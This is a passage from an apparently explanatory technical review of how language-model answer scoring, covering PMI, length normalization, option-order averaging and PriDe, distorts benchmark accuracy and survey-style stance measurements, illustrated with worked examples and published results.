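If competition had been lowering the accuracy of raw scoring, raw accuracy should be higher on the version without it. According to the paper's caption, it is, but the reported results are mixed. Raw accuracy rose for four of the eight models, most clearly for the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT-2 (69.0% to 73.0%), stayed the same for one, and fell for three, including the largest GPT-3 (85.2% to 83.6%).

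With that model, PMI on the original COPA also scored 5.6 points higher than the flipped version. If PMI only had the same effect as the flip, the two scores should be about equal. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the original sentences read more naturally, which is plausible. But raw scoring on the original would have had the same advantage, which could have hidden a real loss of accuracy from competition. The experiment changes the phrasing and removes the competition at the same time, so it doesn't show how large either effect is.

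Even a clear gain from flipping would not have shown that synonyms were the cause, because flipping an item also stops an answer's length and the rarity of its words from affecting its score. "It was 3:30AM" may have lost to "it was 3 AM" for any of these reasons. COPA Flipped is good evidence that an answer's wording can change its score a great deal while its meaning hardly changes, but weak evidence that the main cause is probability being split among synonyms.

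### How much could synonyms take?

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by measuring the total probability the model gave to the answer choices. If the remaining probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options, synonyms cannot have changed the model's choice. For GPT-3's 175-billion-parameter base model in cloze form, with no solved examples, this was true for at most 0.5% of questions on each of three tests (MMLU, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA). In lettered form with one solved example, it was true for 88% to 93%. Competition could therefore have changed the answer to nearly every question in the cloze form, which Holtzman and colleagues used. This doesn't prove that it did, because the remaining probability may belong to replies unrelated to any option.

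If competition were the main obstacle, accuracy should rise as the missing probability moves onto the listed answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that this depends on the model. These are their results on CommonsenseQA with one solved example, in percent:

| Model | Cloze: mass | Cloze: raw | Cloze: PMI | Lettered: mass | Lettered: raw | Lettered: PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B (base) | 1.6 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 97.3 | 18.4 | 17.2 |
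| GPT-3 175B (base) | 4.6 | 63.5 | 68.6 | 98.5 | 48.3 | 21.7 |
| FLAN-T5 (instruction-tuned) | 9.5 | 69.0 | 75.2 | 99.5 | 86.8 | 68.0 |

When the prompt listed lettered options, OPT, an open base model, went from 57% correct to worse than guessing, while nearly all its probability moved onto the listed letters. OPT also did poorly when the prompt listed the options as plain words and the researchers scored the words. It put 76% of its probability on the options but got only 35% of the questions right. Accuracy depends on how that probability is divided among the options, and a model can learn from the list which replies are allowed without getting any better at choosing between them. FLAN-T5 gained a lot from the lettered form, but its training had included CommonsenseQA.

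PMI raised accuracy in nearly all the cloze runs and lowered it in most of the lettered ones. A likely reason is that the prior was measured after a bare "Answer:", without the list of options. The probability of "B" in that context is a poor guide to how the model treats "B" when it stands for an option. Wiegreffe and colleagues also included the list when measuring the prior, and accuracy was lower still. They advise using PMI with base models in cloze form, and using the lettered form without PMI for instruction-tuned models. Most stance studies question instruction-tuned models with lettered or numbered options, so on this evidence they should leave PMI out.

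### Questions that compete for an answer

PMI also has a problem in the cloze form, where it works best. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that removing the competition between wordings introduces competition between questions. An answer that suits many questions has a high prior, so PMI lowers its score on all of them.

Invented numbers for the bath question show both effects. Suppose that after the question about submerging oneself in water, the idea of a bath has probability 0.60, and the model words it as "whirlpool bath" one time in 20, so that option gets 0.03. "Puddle" has no synonyms and gets 0.04, so raw scoring picks the puddle. Suppose also that after "the answer is:", the idea of a bath has probability 0.002, which gives "whirlpool bath" 0.0001, and "puddle" has 0.001. The question makes "whirlpool bath" 300 times as probable and "puddle" 40 times as probable, so PMI picks the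 bath. PMI can undo competition in this way because the one-in-20 factor is in both of the bath's probabilities and cancels when one is divided by the other.

But suppose baths were the answer to many questions, so that the idea of a bath had a prior of 0.03. "Whirlpool bath" would then have a prior of 0.0015, and the question would make it only 20 times as probable. PMI would pick the puddle, even though the idea of a bath is still 15 times as probable as the idea of a puddle after this question. PMI divides out the prior of the idea along with the effect of wording, so it is sure to pick the most probable idea only when the ideas have equal priors.

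On a quiz, the answer key shows whether a popular idea is a distraction. When a study examines a model's opinions, how readily the model voices an idea is part of what the study is meant to measure. If a disposition makes an answer more likely on every question, it also raises that answer's prior, so dividing by the prior removes the disposition from the score.

### PMI applied to a stance

PMI measures how much a question raises an answer's probability, which can be very different from how likely the answer is. Readers of a stance score will probably take it to show how likely the answer is. The table reuses the question "Should cities close their centres to private cars?" in cloze form, with invented probabilities and two possible domain strings. Each ratio is how many times as probable the question makes an answer, and its logarithm is the PMI.

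| Answer | After the question | After "Answer:" | Ratio | After "On cars in cities:" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.08 | 2.5 |
| Yes, mostly | 0.006 | 0.001 | 6 | 0.001 | 6 |
| Ban every car | 0.0003 | 0.000001 | 300 | 0.0002 | 1.5 |

"No" has the highest raw probability. Banning every car has the highest PMI when "Answer:" is the domain string, although the model would give that answer only three times in 10,000. If a study divided the three ratios by their sum to get shares, it would report 97% for the ban.

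"Ban every car" wins because it is rare and mentions cars. A model would rarely write it except in reply to a question about cars, so its probability after a bare "Answer:" is tiny, and any question about cars raises it many times over. By Bayes' rule, the option with the highest PMI is also the one that makes the question most probable. Someone who overheard only "Ban every car" could guess that the question was about cars, whereas "No" could follow almost any question. "Never ban any car" would gain in the same way, so the gain doesn't depend on which side the option takes.

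Extreme positions often need specific and unusual words, while moderate ones can be expressed as "It depends" or "Sometimes", which have high priors because they suit thousands of questions. PMI will therefore tend to favour the ends of a scale over the middle when only the ends are vividly worded. Raw scores have the opposite effect, because they penalise long or unusual wording.

Changing the domain string to "On cars in cities:" removes most of the advantage, because words about cars are now likely in both contexts. "Yes, mostly" then scores highest. The same model has now produced three different stances, depending only on whether the researcher divided by a prior and which one. Dividing by the prior after "Answer:" corrects for how likely an option is as an answer to any question, while using "On cars in cities:" corrects for how likely it is in text about cars in general, which may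 remove most of the opinion being measured.

Published work gives little guidance on which string to use. Biderman and colleagues list an empty string, a start-of-text marker and "Answer:" as options in use. Holtzman and colleagues wrote a string for each task, and Gu and colleagues used "Answer:" throughout. Researchers studying opinions have no accuracy score for choosing a string, just as they have none for choosing a null input. They can only choose several strings before looking at the results and report the range across them.

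PMI can also leave part of the prior in place. *Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking* (2023), which scores a model's summaries of what a user has requested, raises the prior to a power β before dividing:

score = log P(y | x) − β log P(y | domain)

The score equals the raw log-likelihood when β is 0 and PMI when β is 1. For the car question with "Answer:" as the domain string, "No" scores highest until β reaches about 0.56, and "Ban every car" scores highest above that. Researchers can tune β for accuracy when they have an answer key, but an opinion question has none, so they have no basis in the data for choosing 0.5 over 0.6.

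PMI is safest when the options resemble each other. "Close the centre to cars" and "Keep the centre open to cars" are both specific and about cars. Their priors should be similar after any reasonable domain string, so PMI and raw scores should be roughly similar too, and a large difference would be a reason to check the wording. On a fixed scale such as "agree" and "disagree", a single domain string gives each option one prior for the whole questionnaire. PMI then shifts the log-odds of every item by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking, as with contextual calibration. When each item has its own options, the shift differs from item to item, so PMI can also change which topics rank highest by how strongly the model appears to favour one option.

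The ratios in the table show why PMI scores are not probabilities either. Qian and colleagues, who found that PMI scores rose least consistently during the pretraining of small models, note that an answer's corrected score can exceed 1. The difference between two options' PMI scores still works as a kind of log-odds, where zero means that the question multiplied both options' probabilities by the same factor. Converting the scores into shares, such as the 97% for banning cars, can lead readers to mistake them for the probability that the model gives each answer.

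A researcher mainly concerned with synonyms can add up the synonyms' probabilities instead of dividing by a prior. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) assigns complete phrases to categories of meaning, sums the probabilities in each category, and reports the remaining probability as "unexpressed mass". For the car question, "No", "Definitely not" and "I don't think so" would all count towards one position. No list of wordings is complete, as Wiegreffe and colleagues warn, and someone has to decide whether "Not really" belongs with "No". But the total still measures how likely the model is to take that position, and the unexpressed mass shows how much probability the list has missed.

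## Correcting for answer length: from HellaSwag to pretraining checkpoints

Length normalization is cheaper than PMI. The researcher divides an answer's log-likelihood by its length, so there is no second run of the model and no domain string to choose. Length can mean tokens, characters or bytes, the units in which computers store text. For an answer y with m tokens, c characters and b bytes, the three scores are:

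- per token: log P(y | x) / m
- per character: log P(y | x) / c
- per byte: log P(y | x) / b

These scores can favor different answers. In the earlier car example, "No" was one token with probability 0.20, and "Yes, mostly" was three tokens with a total probability of 0.006. The shares in the last column come from exponentiating the scores and renormalizing.

| Score | "No" | "Yes, mostly" | Share for "No" |
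|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | −1.61 | −5.12 | 97% |
| Per token (1 and 3) | −1.61 | −1.71 | 52% |
| Per character (2 and 11) | −0.80 | −0.47 | 42% |

"No" goes from near certainty to second place without any change in the model. Counting the space before each answer as a character, as Gu and colleagues do, would raise the last figure from 42% to 47%.

Dividing by bytes gives the same result as dividing by characters here, because plain English letters take one byte each. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), which compares ways to evaluate models across languages, notes that characters in scripts such as Khmer typically take three. If every option is in Khmer, switching from characters to bytes barely affects the ranking but shrinks the gaps between scores to about a third of their size. A survey in several languages that divided by bytes could therefore make a model's opinions look weaker in Khmer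 than in English.

### When the end of an answer is predictable

Summed log-likelihood favours short answers because adding a token can never raise the sum. The average log-likelihood per token goes up whenever the next token has a higher log probability than the average so far. This can happen at the end of a phrase, since many phrases have endings that are easy to predict.

Suppose that after the car question a model gives "Only" a probability of 0.02, then "in" 0.3, "an" 0.5 and "emergency" 0.9. The whole answer has a probability of 0.0027, so "No", at 0.2, is 74 times as probable. But the average log probability per token is −1.48 for "Only in an emergency" and −1.61 for "No", so averaging ranks the less probable answer first. Most of the longer answer's improbability comes from "Only" and "in". The last two words mostly finish a stock phrase, but they raise the average because they are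 half of the tokens in it.

The same tendency appears in longer texts. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that average log probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that log probability rises steadily from the start of a response to its end, which gives longer responses a higher average. Survey options seldom reach twenty tokens, so stock phrases are probably a bigger problem for them than token position.

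*LBR* (2026) provides direct evidence of overcorrection with short texts. It studies models that recommend items by scoring their names or descriptions, and it divides the log-likelihood by the length raised to a power α, where 0 leaves the sum unchanged and 1 gives the average. Dividing could bias recommendations towards long items and lower accuracy. Accuracy was often best with α close to 0, which left much of the original bias in place. *LBR* attributes the failure to treating all tokens as equally informative.

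The danger is greater when the prompt lists the options and the researcher scores their full text. Gu and colleagues point out that once the first few tokens have settled which option the model is copying, the remaining tokens have probabilities near one. Suppose a one-token option has probability 0.60, and a ten-token option has probability 0.05 on its first token and one on each of the other nine. The geometric mean probabilities per token are 0.60 and 0.74, so the long option wins. In this format the summed log-probability is only slightly biased against long options, and dividing it by length does more harm than good.

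### HellaSwag and the prior

The best-known success of averaging is HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage. Holtzman and colleagues found that it helped larger versions of GPT-3 more (accuracy in percent):

| GPT-3 parameters | Summed | Averaged | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 34.5 | 41.4 | 6.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 40.8 | 53.5 | 12.7 |
| 13 billion | 48.8 | 66.2 | 17.4 |
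| 175 billion | 57.6 | 77.2 | 19.6 |

Holtzman and colleagues found little explanation in earlier work for why averaging helps, beyond the intuition that long answers need compensation. They raise the possibility that models assign slightly too much probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, so longer answers lose more probability in total.

They also conjecture that an answer's length is a proxy for its prior probability. Common tokenizers build a vocabulary in which most tokens are about equally frequent. A crude estimate of an answer's prior multiplies the frequencies of its tokens and ignores their order. If every token were equally frequent, this estimate would depend only on the number of tokens, so correcting for that number would do roughly what PMI does.

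The resemblance between PMI and averaging does not extend to HellaSwag, where PMI lowered accuracy and averaging raised it. The conjecture could still hold if length captures only part of the prior. PMI divides out both the length and the strangeness of the wrong endings, while averaging leaves in the score the strangeness that helps to identify them.

Dividing by length works much less well on some tasks with fixed labels, which resemble survey scales more than HellaSwag does. On TREC, where the model sorts questions into types, it cut the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 47.2% to 25.4%. On SST-5, which grades film reviews on five levels, it raised accuracy by 11 points for the 13-billion-parameter model, lowered it by five points for the 6.7-billion one and hardly changed it for the other two. When every item has the same labels, dividing by length raises the scores of the same long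 labels relative to the shorter ones each time, even if their scores were not too low.

### The tokenizer argument

Many researchers use the normalization built into the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free program from the research group EleutherAI. It reports two accuracies for multiple-choice tests. For "acc", the model's answer is the option with the highest summed log-likelihood. For "acc_norm", each sum is first divided by the option's length in bytes. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, reports the harness's length-normalized scores so that short answers such as "(0,0)" don't have an advantage.

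*Multiple choice normalization*, a 2021 EleutherAI blog post by Leo Gao, argues for dividing by bytes rather than tokens. Two models could give every string the same probability and still get different per-token scores, because their tokenizers split the text into different numbers of tokens. The harness therefore leaves out the per-token score, although OpenAI used it for most tests of GPT-3. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tools for evaluating tokenizers, also divides by bytes to make models comparable.

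Gu and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter for multiple choice, because the normalization only has to rank the answers to one question within one model, and those answers all share a tokenizer. That resolves the concern about comparing scores between models, but the ranking can depend on the tokenizer too. If a second model split "mostly" into "most" and "ly" and gave the whole answer the same probability, "Yes, mostly" would have four tokens. Its average would rise from −1.71 to −1.28, above the −1.61 for "No". Two models with identical probabilities would then appear to disagree about cars, which is a serious flaw in a study that compares models' opinions.

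Their second objection is harder to answer. "Yes" has one letter more than "no", so dividing by characters favors it for no good reason. If the two words share all the probability, "no" needs about 57% of it to score higher. "Agree" needs about 58% against "disagree". Dividing by bytes has the same problem, and dividing by tokens leaves the comparison unchanged only if each word is a single token.

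### How OLMES chooses

OLMES, the standard proposed by Gu and colleagues, assigns a normalization to each test instead of using one for all of them. These are the average accuracies of their 15 base models on the tests in cloze form, with five solved examples in the prompt. PIQA covers everyday physical tasks, and Social IQa covers social situations.

| Test | Summed | Character | Token | PMI | OLMES uses |
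|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 61.2 | Character |
| ARC Easy | 77.0 | 78.7 | 76.5 | 70.0 | Character |
| Social IQa | 51.5 | 57.4 | 56.2 | 53.0 | Character |
| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 64.1 | Character |
| MMLU | 39.5 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 42.2 | Character |
| ARC Challenge | 43.7 | 47.3 | 46.4 | 49.0 | PMI |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6 | 67.6 | 65.3 | 68.4 | PMI |
| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 42.5 | 44.2 | 54.1 | PMI |
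| BoolQ | 77.4 | 77.8 | 77.4 | 70.5 | None |

OLMES's choice of normalization for each test is based on accuracy, computation and principle. It uses PMI for tests whose answers tend to contain unexpected words. On MMLU, PMI was the best choice for eight of the 15 models, but OLMES uses character normalization because it did as well on average without a second run of the model. OLMES uses no normalization for BoolQ, even though dividing by characters scored slightly higher, because that gain came from the extra letter in "yes". It also uses none for WinoGrande, a tenth test, because the model scores the same ending after every option, as in COPA Flipped.

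Following the standard lowers accuracy only slightly. Compared with picking the best normalization for each model separately, accuracy was lower by an average of 1.1 points on BoolQ and 0.6 or less on the other benchmarks. Token and character averages were never more than 2.3 points apart.

Further training can change which normalization works best. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small fine-tuned models, dividing by characters often worked better than dividing by tokens on HellaSwag and PIQA. But dividing by tokens often worked better for models trained to output the label of the right answer. The OLMES normalization assignments come from base models, so they may not suit instruction-tuned models.

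### The Oslo study

Qian and colleagues, at the University of Oslo, object that OLMES chose its settings by convention and accuracy. They ask which settings give a developer useful information during pretraining. To choose between collections of text, developers often train a small model on each and keep the collection whose model does best. This works only if the scores reflect the training rather than the test's setup.

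They evaluated 26 models of two billion parameters on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens in one language, and the models differed only in their pretraining text. They scored 11 checkpoints of each model, which are copies saved partway through training. They then repeated the analysis on checkpoints of three larger models, OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B.

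Three measures judged each set-up:

- Steady improvement is the rank correlation between the amount of training and the score.
- Separation from chance is the gap between the best final score and guessing, divided by how much scores wobble over a model's last five checkpoints.
- Ranking consistency is how well the order of the models at one checkpoint matches the order at the next, leaving out early training.

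Qian and colleagues isolated the effect of a single choice, such as the normalization, by comparing pairs of set-ups that differed only in that choice. An alternative's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which it scored higher, with ties counting as half, averaged over the three measures.

Character normalization led narrowly among the small models, winning 55% of its comparisons. The best method also depended on the measure. Character normalization did best on steady improvement (64%), PMI on separation from chance (66%), and uncorrected scores on ranking consistency (57%). PMI won only 18% of its comparisons on steady improvement, and its figure for separation from chance fell to 17% in the larger models.

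Another of their summaries makes character normalization look stronger than this. The overall ratings of all set-ups that use it average 0.59, against 0.41 for each alternative. But outside Norwegian, the team had the most informative metric, the probability of the correct answer, only in its character-normalized version, and this raised character normalization's average. The 55% figure avoids this problem because the set-ups in each pair use the same metric.

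The evidence on PMI is also limited, because PMI scores were missing for French and covered only five of the 11 Spanish multiple-choice tasks. Qian and colleagues also measured the prior after an empty context, a method Holtzman and colleagues had found unreliable, so a domain string might have worked better.

Other choices mattered far more than normalization, at least in the small models:

| Option | Win rate, small models | Win rate, larger models |
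|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Cloze form | 76% | 61% |
| Lettered form | 20% | 38% |
| One prompt wording only | 37% | 35% |

Accuracy was a poor measure early on because a question adds nothing to the score until the right answer overtakes the others, even if its probability has been rising for a long time. For the small models, prompts with five solved examples also did better than prompts with none in 70% of comparisons. Qian and colleagues treat the differences between the columns as suggestive because there were only three larger models.

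Their most striking example compares two complete set-ups that ranked the six Norwegian models in nearly opposite orders, with a Kendall's tau of −0.6. Tau ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones, and with six models −0.6 means that 12 of the 15 pairs switched order. The model trained on a web collection called MADLAD-400 came first in one ranking and last in the other.

The reversal must come almost entirely from differences in the form of the question, the metric, the rescaling of scores and the way of averaging over tasks. The set-ups also differed in normalization, as one used none and the other divided by characters. But the second set-up used the lettered form, where every answer is a single letter, so there was no difference in length to correct. Some of the reversal may be noise, because the lettered form won just 2% of its comparisons on steady improvement in models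 this small.

### Length and stances

Qian and colleagues caution that their recommended settings are informative but not necessarily the most valid. The difference between informative and valid is larger when measuring stances. A model that learns more should answer more test questions correctly, so a steadily rising test score probably reflects real improvement. But there is no reason to expect a model's support for car-free centres to rise with training. A steady rise could mean that the model is getting better at predicting long sentences, which would favour whichever option is longer.

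Separation from chance also transfers poorly to stance scores. If chance means an even split between the options, a model with no opinion should score at chance, so choosing settings that move scores away from chance would favour those that produce strong opinions. Ranking consistency is more useful, because a stance score that reorders the models at every checkpoint is too noisy to compare them, but a score with a constant bias towards short options would also pass this test. Where developers release the last few checkpoints, it is worth measuring how much the score varies across them, because a difference between two models that is smaller than this variation shouldn't count as a difference of opinion.

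Length normalization also changes what a stance score means. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' answers back to their training data, describes the exponentiated average of an answer's token log-probabilities as the model's "relative preference" for that answer. By that measure, "No" scores 0.20 and "Yes, mostly" scores 0.18, although the model is 33 times as likely to produce "No". The score measures how predictable the wording is per token, not how often the model would give the answer.

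Probability outside the listed options does not affect ordinary log-odds, but it can change which option wins after length normalization. The two earlier models put 72% and 3% on "Agree" and 24% and 1% on "Disagree". When each log-probability is divided by the option's character count, "Agree" still scores higher for the first model, but "Disagree" scores higher for the second (−0.58 against −0.70). Renormalizing before the division would make "Agree" win for both. A study that normalizes by length therefore has to report whether it renormalizes before or after dividing.

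Per-character scores can rank answers correctly but misstate how strongly the model prefers one. If two answers are 20 characters each and one is 100 times as probable as the other, the more probable answer has a raw share of 99%, but its share computed from per-character scores is only 56%. Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by writing options of about the same length, such as "Close the centre to cars" and "Open the centre to cars", and using the summed scores. When the options have to differ in length, reporting both summed and normalized results lets readers see for which items the preferred answer changes.

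## Averaging over option orders: permutations and estimated label priors

Lettered options avoid the length problem, but a model's preference for certain letters can distort the options' scores. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, gave Llama-30B 1,000 MMLU questions with the right answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The model chose A 35% of the time and D 16%. Its accuracy on MMLU was 53.1% with the original option order, 68.2% when they moved every right answer to A, and 41.2% when they moved them all to D.

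A model that favours option A might be favouring either the letter or the first position. Zheng and colleagues measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters that hold the right answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points. Removing the letters cut it to 1.0, while shuffling them left it at 5.1, so the team concluded that most of the bias comes from the letter tokens. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found instead that position mattered more than the letter on legal questions.

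Researchers can correct for a model's preferences for certain letters and certain positions without separating the two effects. They keep the letters in their usual order and move the options among them, so that each option appears at every letter and position. This can't remove an advantage that comes from an option's own text, because the text moves with the option.

### All orders or one rotation

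Full permutation averaging prompts the model with the question and its options in every possible order, then averages the probability each option receives, whichever letter labels it. With n options this takes n! prompts. Cyclic averaging uses only the n rotations of the list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC), so each option appears under each letter once.

| Options | Full | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
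| 4 | 24 | 4 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 7 |

With two options, the methods are identical. Suppose a model answers the question about closing city centres to private cars as follows:

| A | B | Probability of A | Probability of "Close" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Keep open | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Keep open | Close | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The model picks A both times. Averaging the last column gives "Close" 0.55, a very slight lean.

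With more than two options, cyclic averaging doesn't balance which options are next to each other. In three of the four rotations above, option B comes directly after option A, so the average still includes any effect of one option on the next. Zheng and colleagues got similar results with other sets of four orders that also gave each option each letter once.

Rotation also breaks up rating scales. A rotated agreement scale might start at "Neutral" and jump from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree" halfway down. Reversing the scale keeps it readable and takes only two prompts, but it corrects less of the letter bias. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows that multiplying the probabilities from an order and its reversal cancels a preference that rises or falls steadily from the first letter to the last, but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones.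 On four-option tests, the remaining preference was on average about half the size of the original. On a five-point scale, the midpoint has the letter C in both orders, so a bias toward C will still make the model look neutral.

### PriDe: estimating the letter prior

Zheng and colleagues wanted a cheaper correction than running every question several times. Their method, PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation), assumes that a letter's probability is a product of two parts, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add to one:

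P(letter | question, order) ∝ prior(letter) × preference(option at that letter)

The method then works as follows:

1. Pick a small random sample of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in all n rotations.
2. For each letter, average the log-probabilities over the rotations. Every letter has held every option once, so the options add the same amount to each letter's average. Any difference between the averages must come from the prior.
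3. Exponentiate and renormalize these averages to get the letter prior for that question, then average the priors over the sample.
4. Ask every remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by the prior, and renormalize.

In the car example, the average log-probability is −0.07 for A and −3.07 for B, which gives a prior of 95% for A and 5% for B. If the sample produces the same prior, a single prompt with "Close" at A is enough to compute the corrected probabilities. Dividing that prompt's probabilities by the priors gives 0.982 / 0.953 = 1.03 for A and 0.018 / 0.047 = 0.38 for B. After renormalization, "Close" has a probability of 73%.

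PriDe divides by a prior, as contextual calibration does, but it measures the prior on real questions instead of on "N/A". It also avoids the problem Batch Calibration had with the questionnaire about cars. A model that answers in favor of every restriction on cars will choose "Agree" whichever letter labels that option, so this pattern doesn't enter the letter prior.

Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on 20 models, with no solved examples in the prompt. The table gives average changes in percentage points from the uncorrected results. The percentages after PriDe are the sample sizes.

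| Test | Method | Prompts per question | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (4 options) | Cyclic | 4 | +5.7 | −8.6 |
| ARC | PriDe, 5% | 1.15 | +1.3 | −5.6 |
| ARC | PriDe, 40% | 2.2 | +2.9 | −7.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (5 options) | Cyclic | 5 | +7.9 | −11.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | PriDe, 5% | 1.2 | +1.7 | −6.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | PriDe, 40% | 2.6 | +4.0 | −8.9 |

With a 5% sample, PriDe achieved over 60% of cyclic averaging's reduction in bias but less than a quarter of its gain in accuracy. The team also ran full averaging on the four-option tests, which took 24 prompts per question, but skipped it on CommonsenseQA because it required too much computation. They judged PriDe better than full or cyclic averaging when there is only enough computation to apply those methods to a fraction of the questions.

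Larger samples help mainly because PriDe applies cyclic averaging to the sampled questions. The ARC results are consistent with a gain of about 1.1 points on questions corrected with the reused prior and 5.7 on sampled ones. Mixing the two corrections is harmless on a quiz but a problem for stance scores. In the car example, "Close" would get 0.55 if the question was sampled and 0.73 if it wasn't, so the reported strength would depend on random sampling. Questionnaires are usually short enough to avoid this by asking every item in every rotation, which takes 250 prompts for fifty items with five options each.

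### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The gap between 0.55 and 0.73 arises because the two methods average different quantities. Let c be the model's preference for "Close" over "Keep open", and b its preference for the letter A over B, both in log-odds. Suppose c and b add. This additive-bias model is PriDe's assumption written in logarithms, and the results below are derived from it, not measured.

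With "Close" at A, its log-odds are c + b. With "Close" at B, they are c − b. Averaging the log-odds gives c, whatever the size of b. Averaging the probabilities gives:

½ [σ(c + b) + σ(c − b)], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns log-odds into a probability. It flattens near 0 and 1, so a strong letter bias pushes one order towards 1 and the other towards 0, and their mean moves towards one half. For c = 1:

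| Letter bias b | "Close" at A | "Close" at B | Mean probability | From mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

A strong letter bias can therefore make a real preference look like indifference, so nearly uniform survey answers after averaging may not mean that the model has no preference. With two options, the preferred option still has the higher mean probability, so accuracy on a two-option quiz wouldn't reveal the problem. Zheng and colleagues noticed that cyclic averaging "remarkably flattens" the model's probabilities and attributed this to mixing the predictions from several orders.

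With more than two options, the equivalent is to average each option's log-probabilities across orders, exponentiate and renormalize. Multiplying the probabilities from two orders without taking the square root doubles the average log-odds and would give 0.88 here.

The additive model fails when the letter bias changes with the order. Suppose c is 1, and b is 3 when "Close" comes first but only 1 when "Keep open" does. The log-odds are then 4 and 0, and their mean of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, which overstates the preference. The mean probability is 0.74, which happens to be close to the correct 0.73. The additive model also fails if reading one option first changes how the language model judges the other, because there is no single c to recover.

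Log-odds are also harder to use when probabilities are estimated from samples, as Zheng and colleagues did with 100 sampled answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose interface gave no probabilities. An option that never appears in the sample gets an estimated probability of zero, which has no logarithm. The researcher then has to add a small amount to every count, and the choice of amount affects the result.

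In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) incidentally tested the additive model. They gave 1,200 quiz questions to two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with the options in eight orders: the four rotations of the original list and the four rotations of its reverse. If biases were additive, averaging log-probabilities over either set of four would give exactly the same result. But for a compressed version of the smaller model, the two averages gave different answers on 27% of the questions.

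So the additive model is clearly wrong for that system, but averaging log-probabilities still gave less disagreement than averaging probabilities (31%) or taking a majority vote (33%). It gave the lowest disagreement in all eight combinations of model and compression that still performed above chance. The three methods had about the same accuracy.

The flattening from averaging probabilities can be useful on a quiz. Khan and colleagues found that the uncompressed smaller model averaged 68% confidence but was right 49% of the time. After averaging probabilities over four orders, its confidence fell to 58% and its accuracy rose to 55%. The car question has no right answer, so this result is no reason to prefer 0.55 to 0.73 there. A stance study could report both averages and the scores from each order.

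### Flip rate and positional skew

Ok and colleagues explain why PriDe and averaging have different effects by asking each question in every rotation of its options and splitting the imbalance in how often the model chooses each letter into two factors. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes with the rotation. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of the answers to those questions. Their product is exactly the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. When the chosen option stays the same, the model chooses each letter once across the rotations, so only the questions that flip can make the shares uneven.

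Two models can choose label A equally often but differ in how often option order changes their answers and how strongly those answers favor A. Suppose two models each answer 100 two-option questions in both orders, and both choose A 54% of the time. The first picks a different option when the order is reversed on 40 questions, and 60% of its answers to those questions are A. The second does this on only 10 questions, but 90% of its answers to them are A. If these were opinion items, the first model would have no stable answer on 40 of them, which the 54% doesn't show.

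The team tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. Their reversal product multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reversed order. These are average results on tests with at least three options:

| Correction | Range of accuracy across letters (points) | Pairs of models that swap rank | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in stable wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
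| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | 0 | 0 |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe reduced the skew but barely changed the flip rate. The reversal product removed about a third of the flips and part of the skew. Both made accuracy depend less on which letter labeled the right answer, but only the reversal product made the ranking of models more stable across rotations.

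Averaging also made some existing errors more consistent, as the last column shows. The share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy. In nine out of ten of these new cases, the wrong option had already been the model's most frequent choice across the orders.

On opinion items, consistency after averaging is weak evidence of a stance, because a cyclic average is the same whichever rotation the researcher starts from. The flip rate before averaging is more informative. Ok and colleagues found that flips occurred mostly on questions where the model's top two options had similar probabilities. Under the additive model with two options, the answer flips exactly when the letter bias is larger than the preference. A flip could therefore mean that the bias is strong, as in the car example, or that the model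 hardly has a preference.

### The cost of extra orders

Khan and colleagues at Intel studied whether someone running a model on their own machine should use a fixed budget for extra option orders or for more precise weights. They measured the budget by the amount of weight data read, counting one run at the full 16 bits per weight as 1. Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces the amount read per run but can make the model worse.

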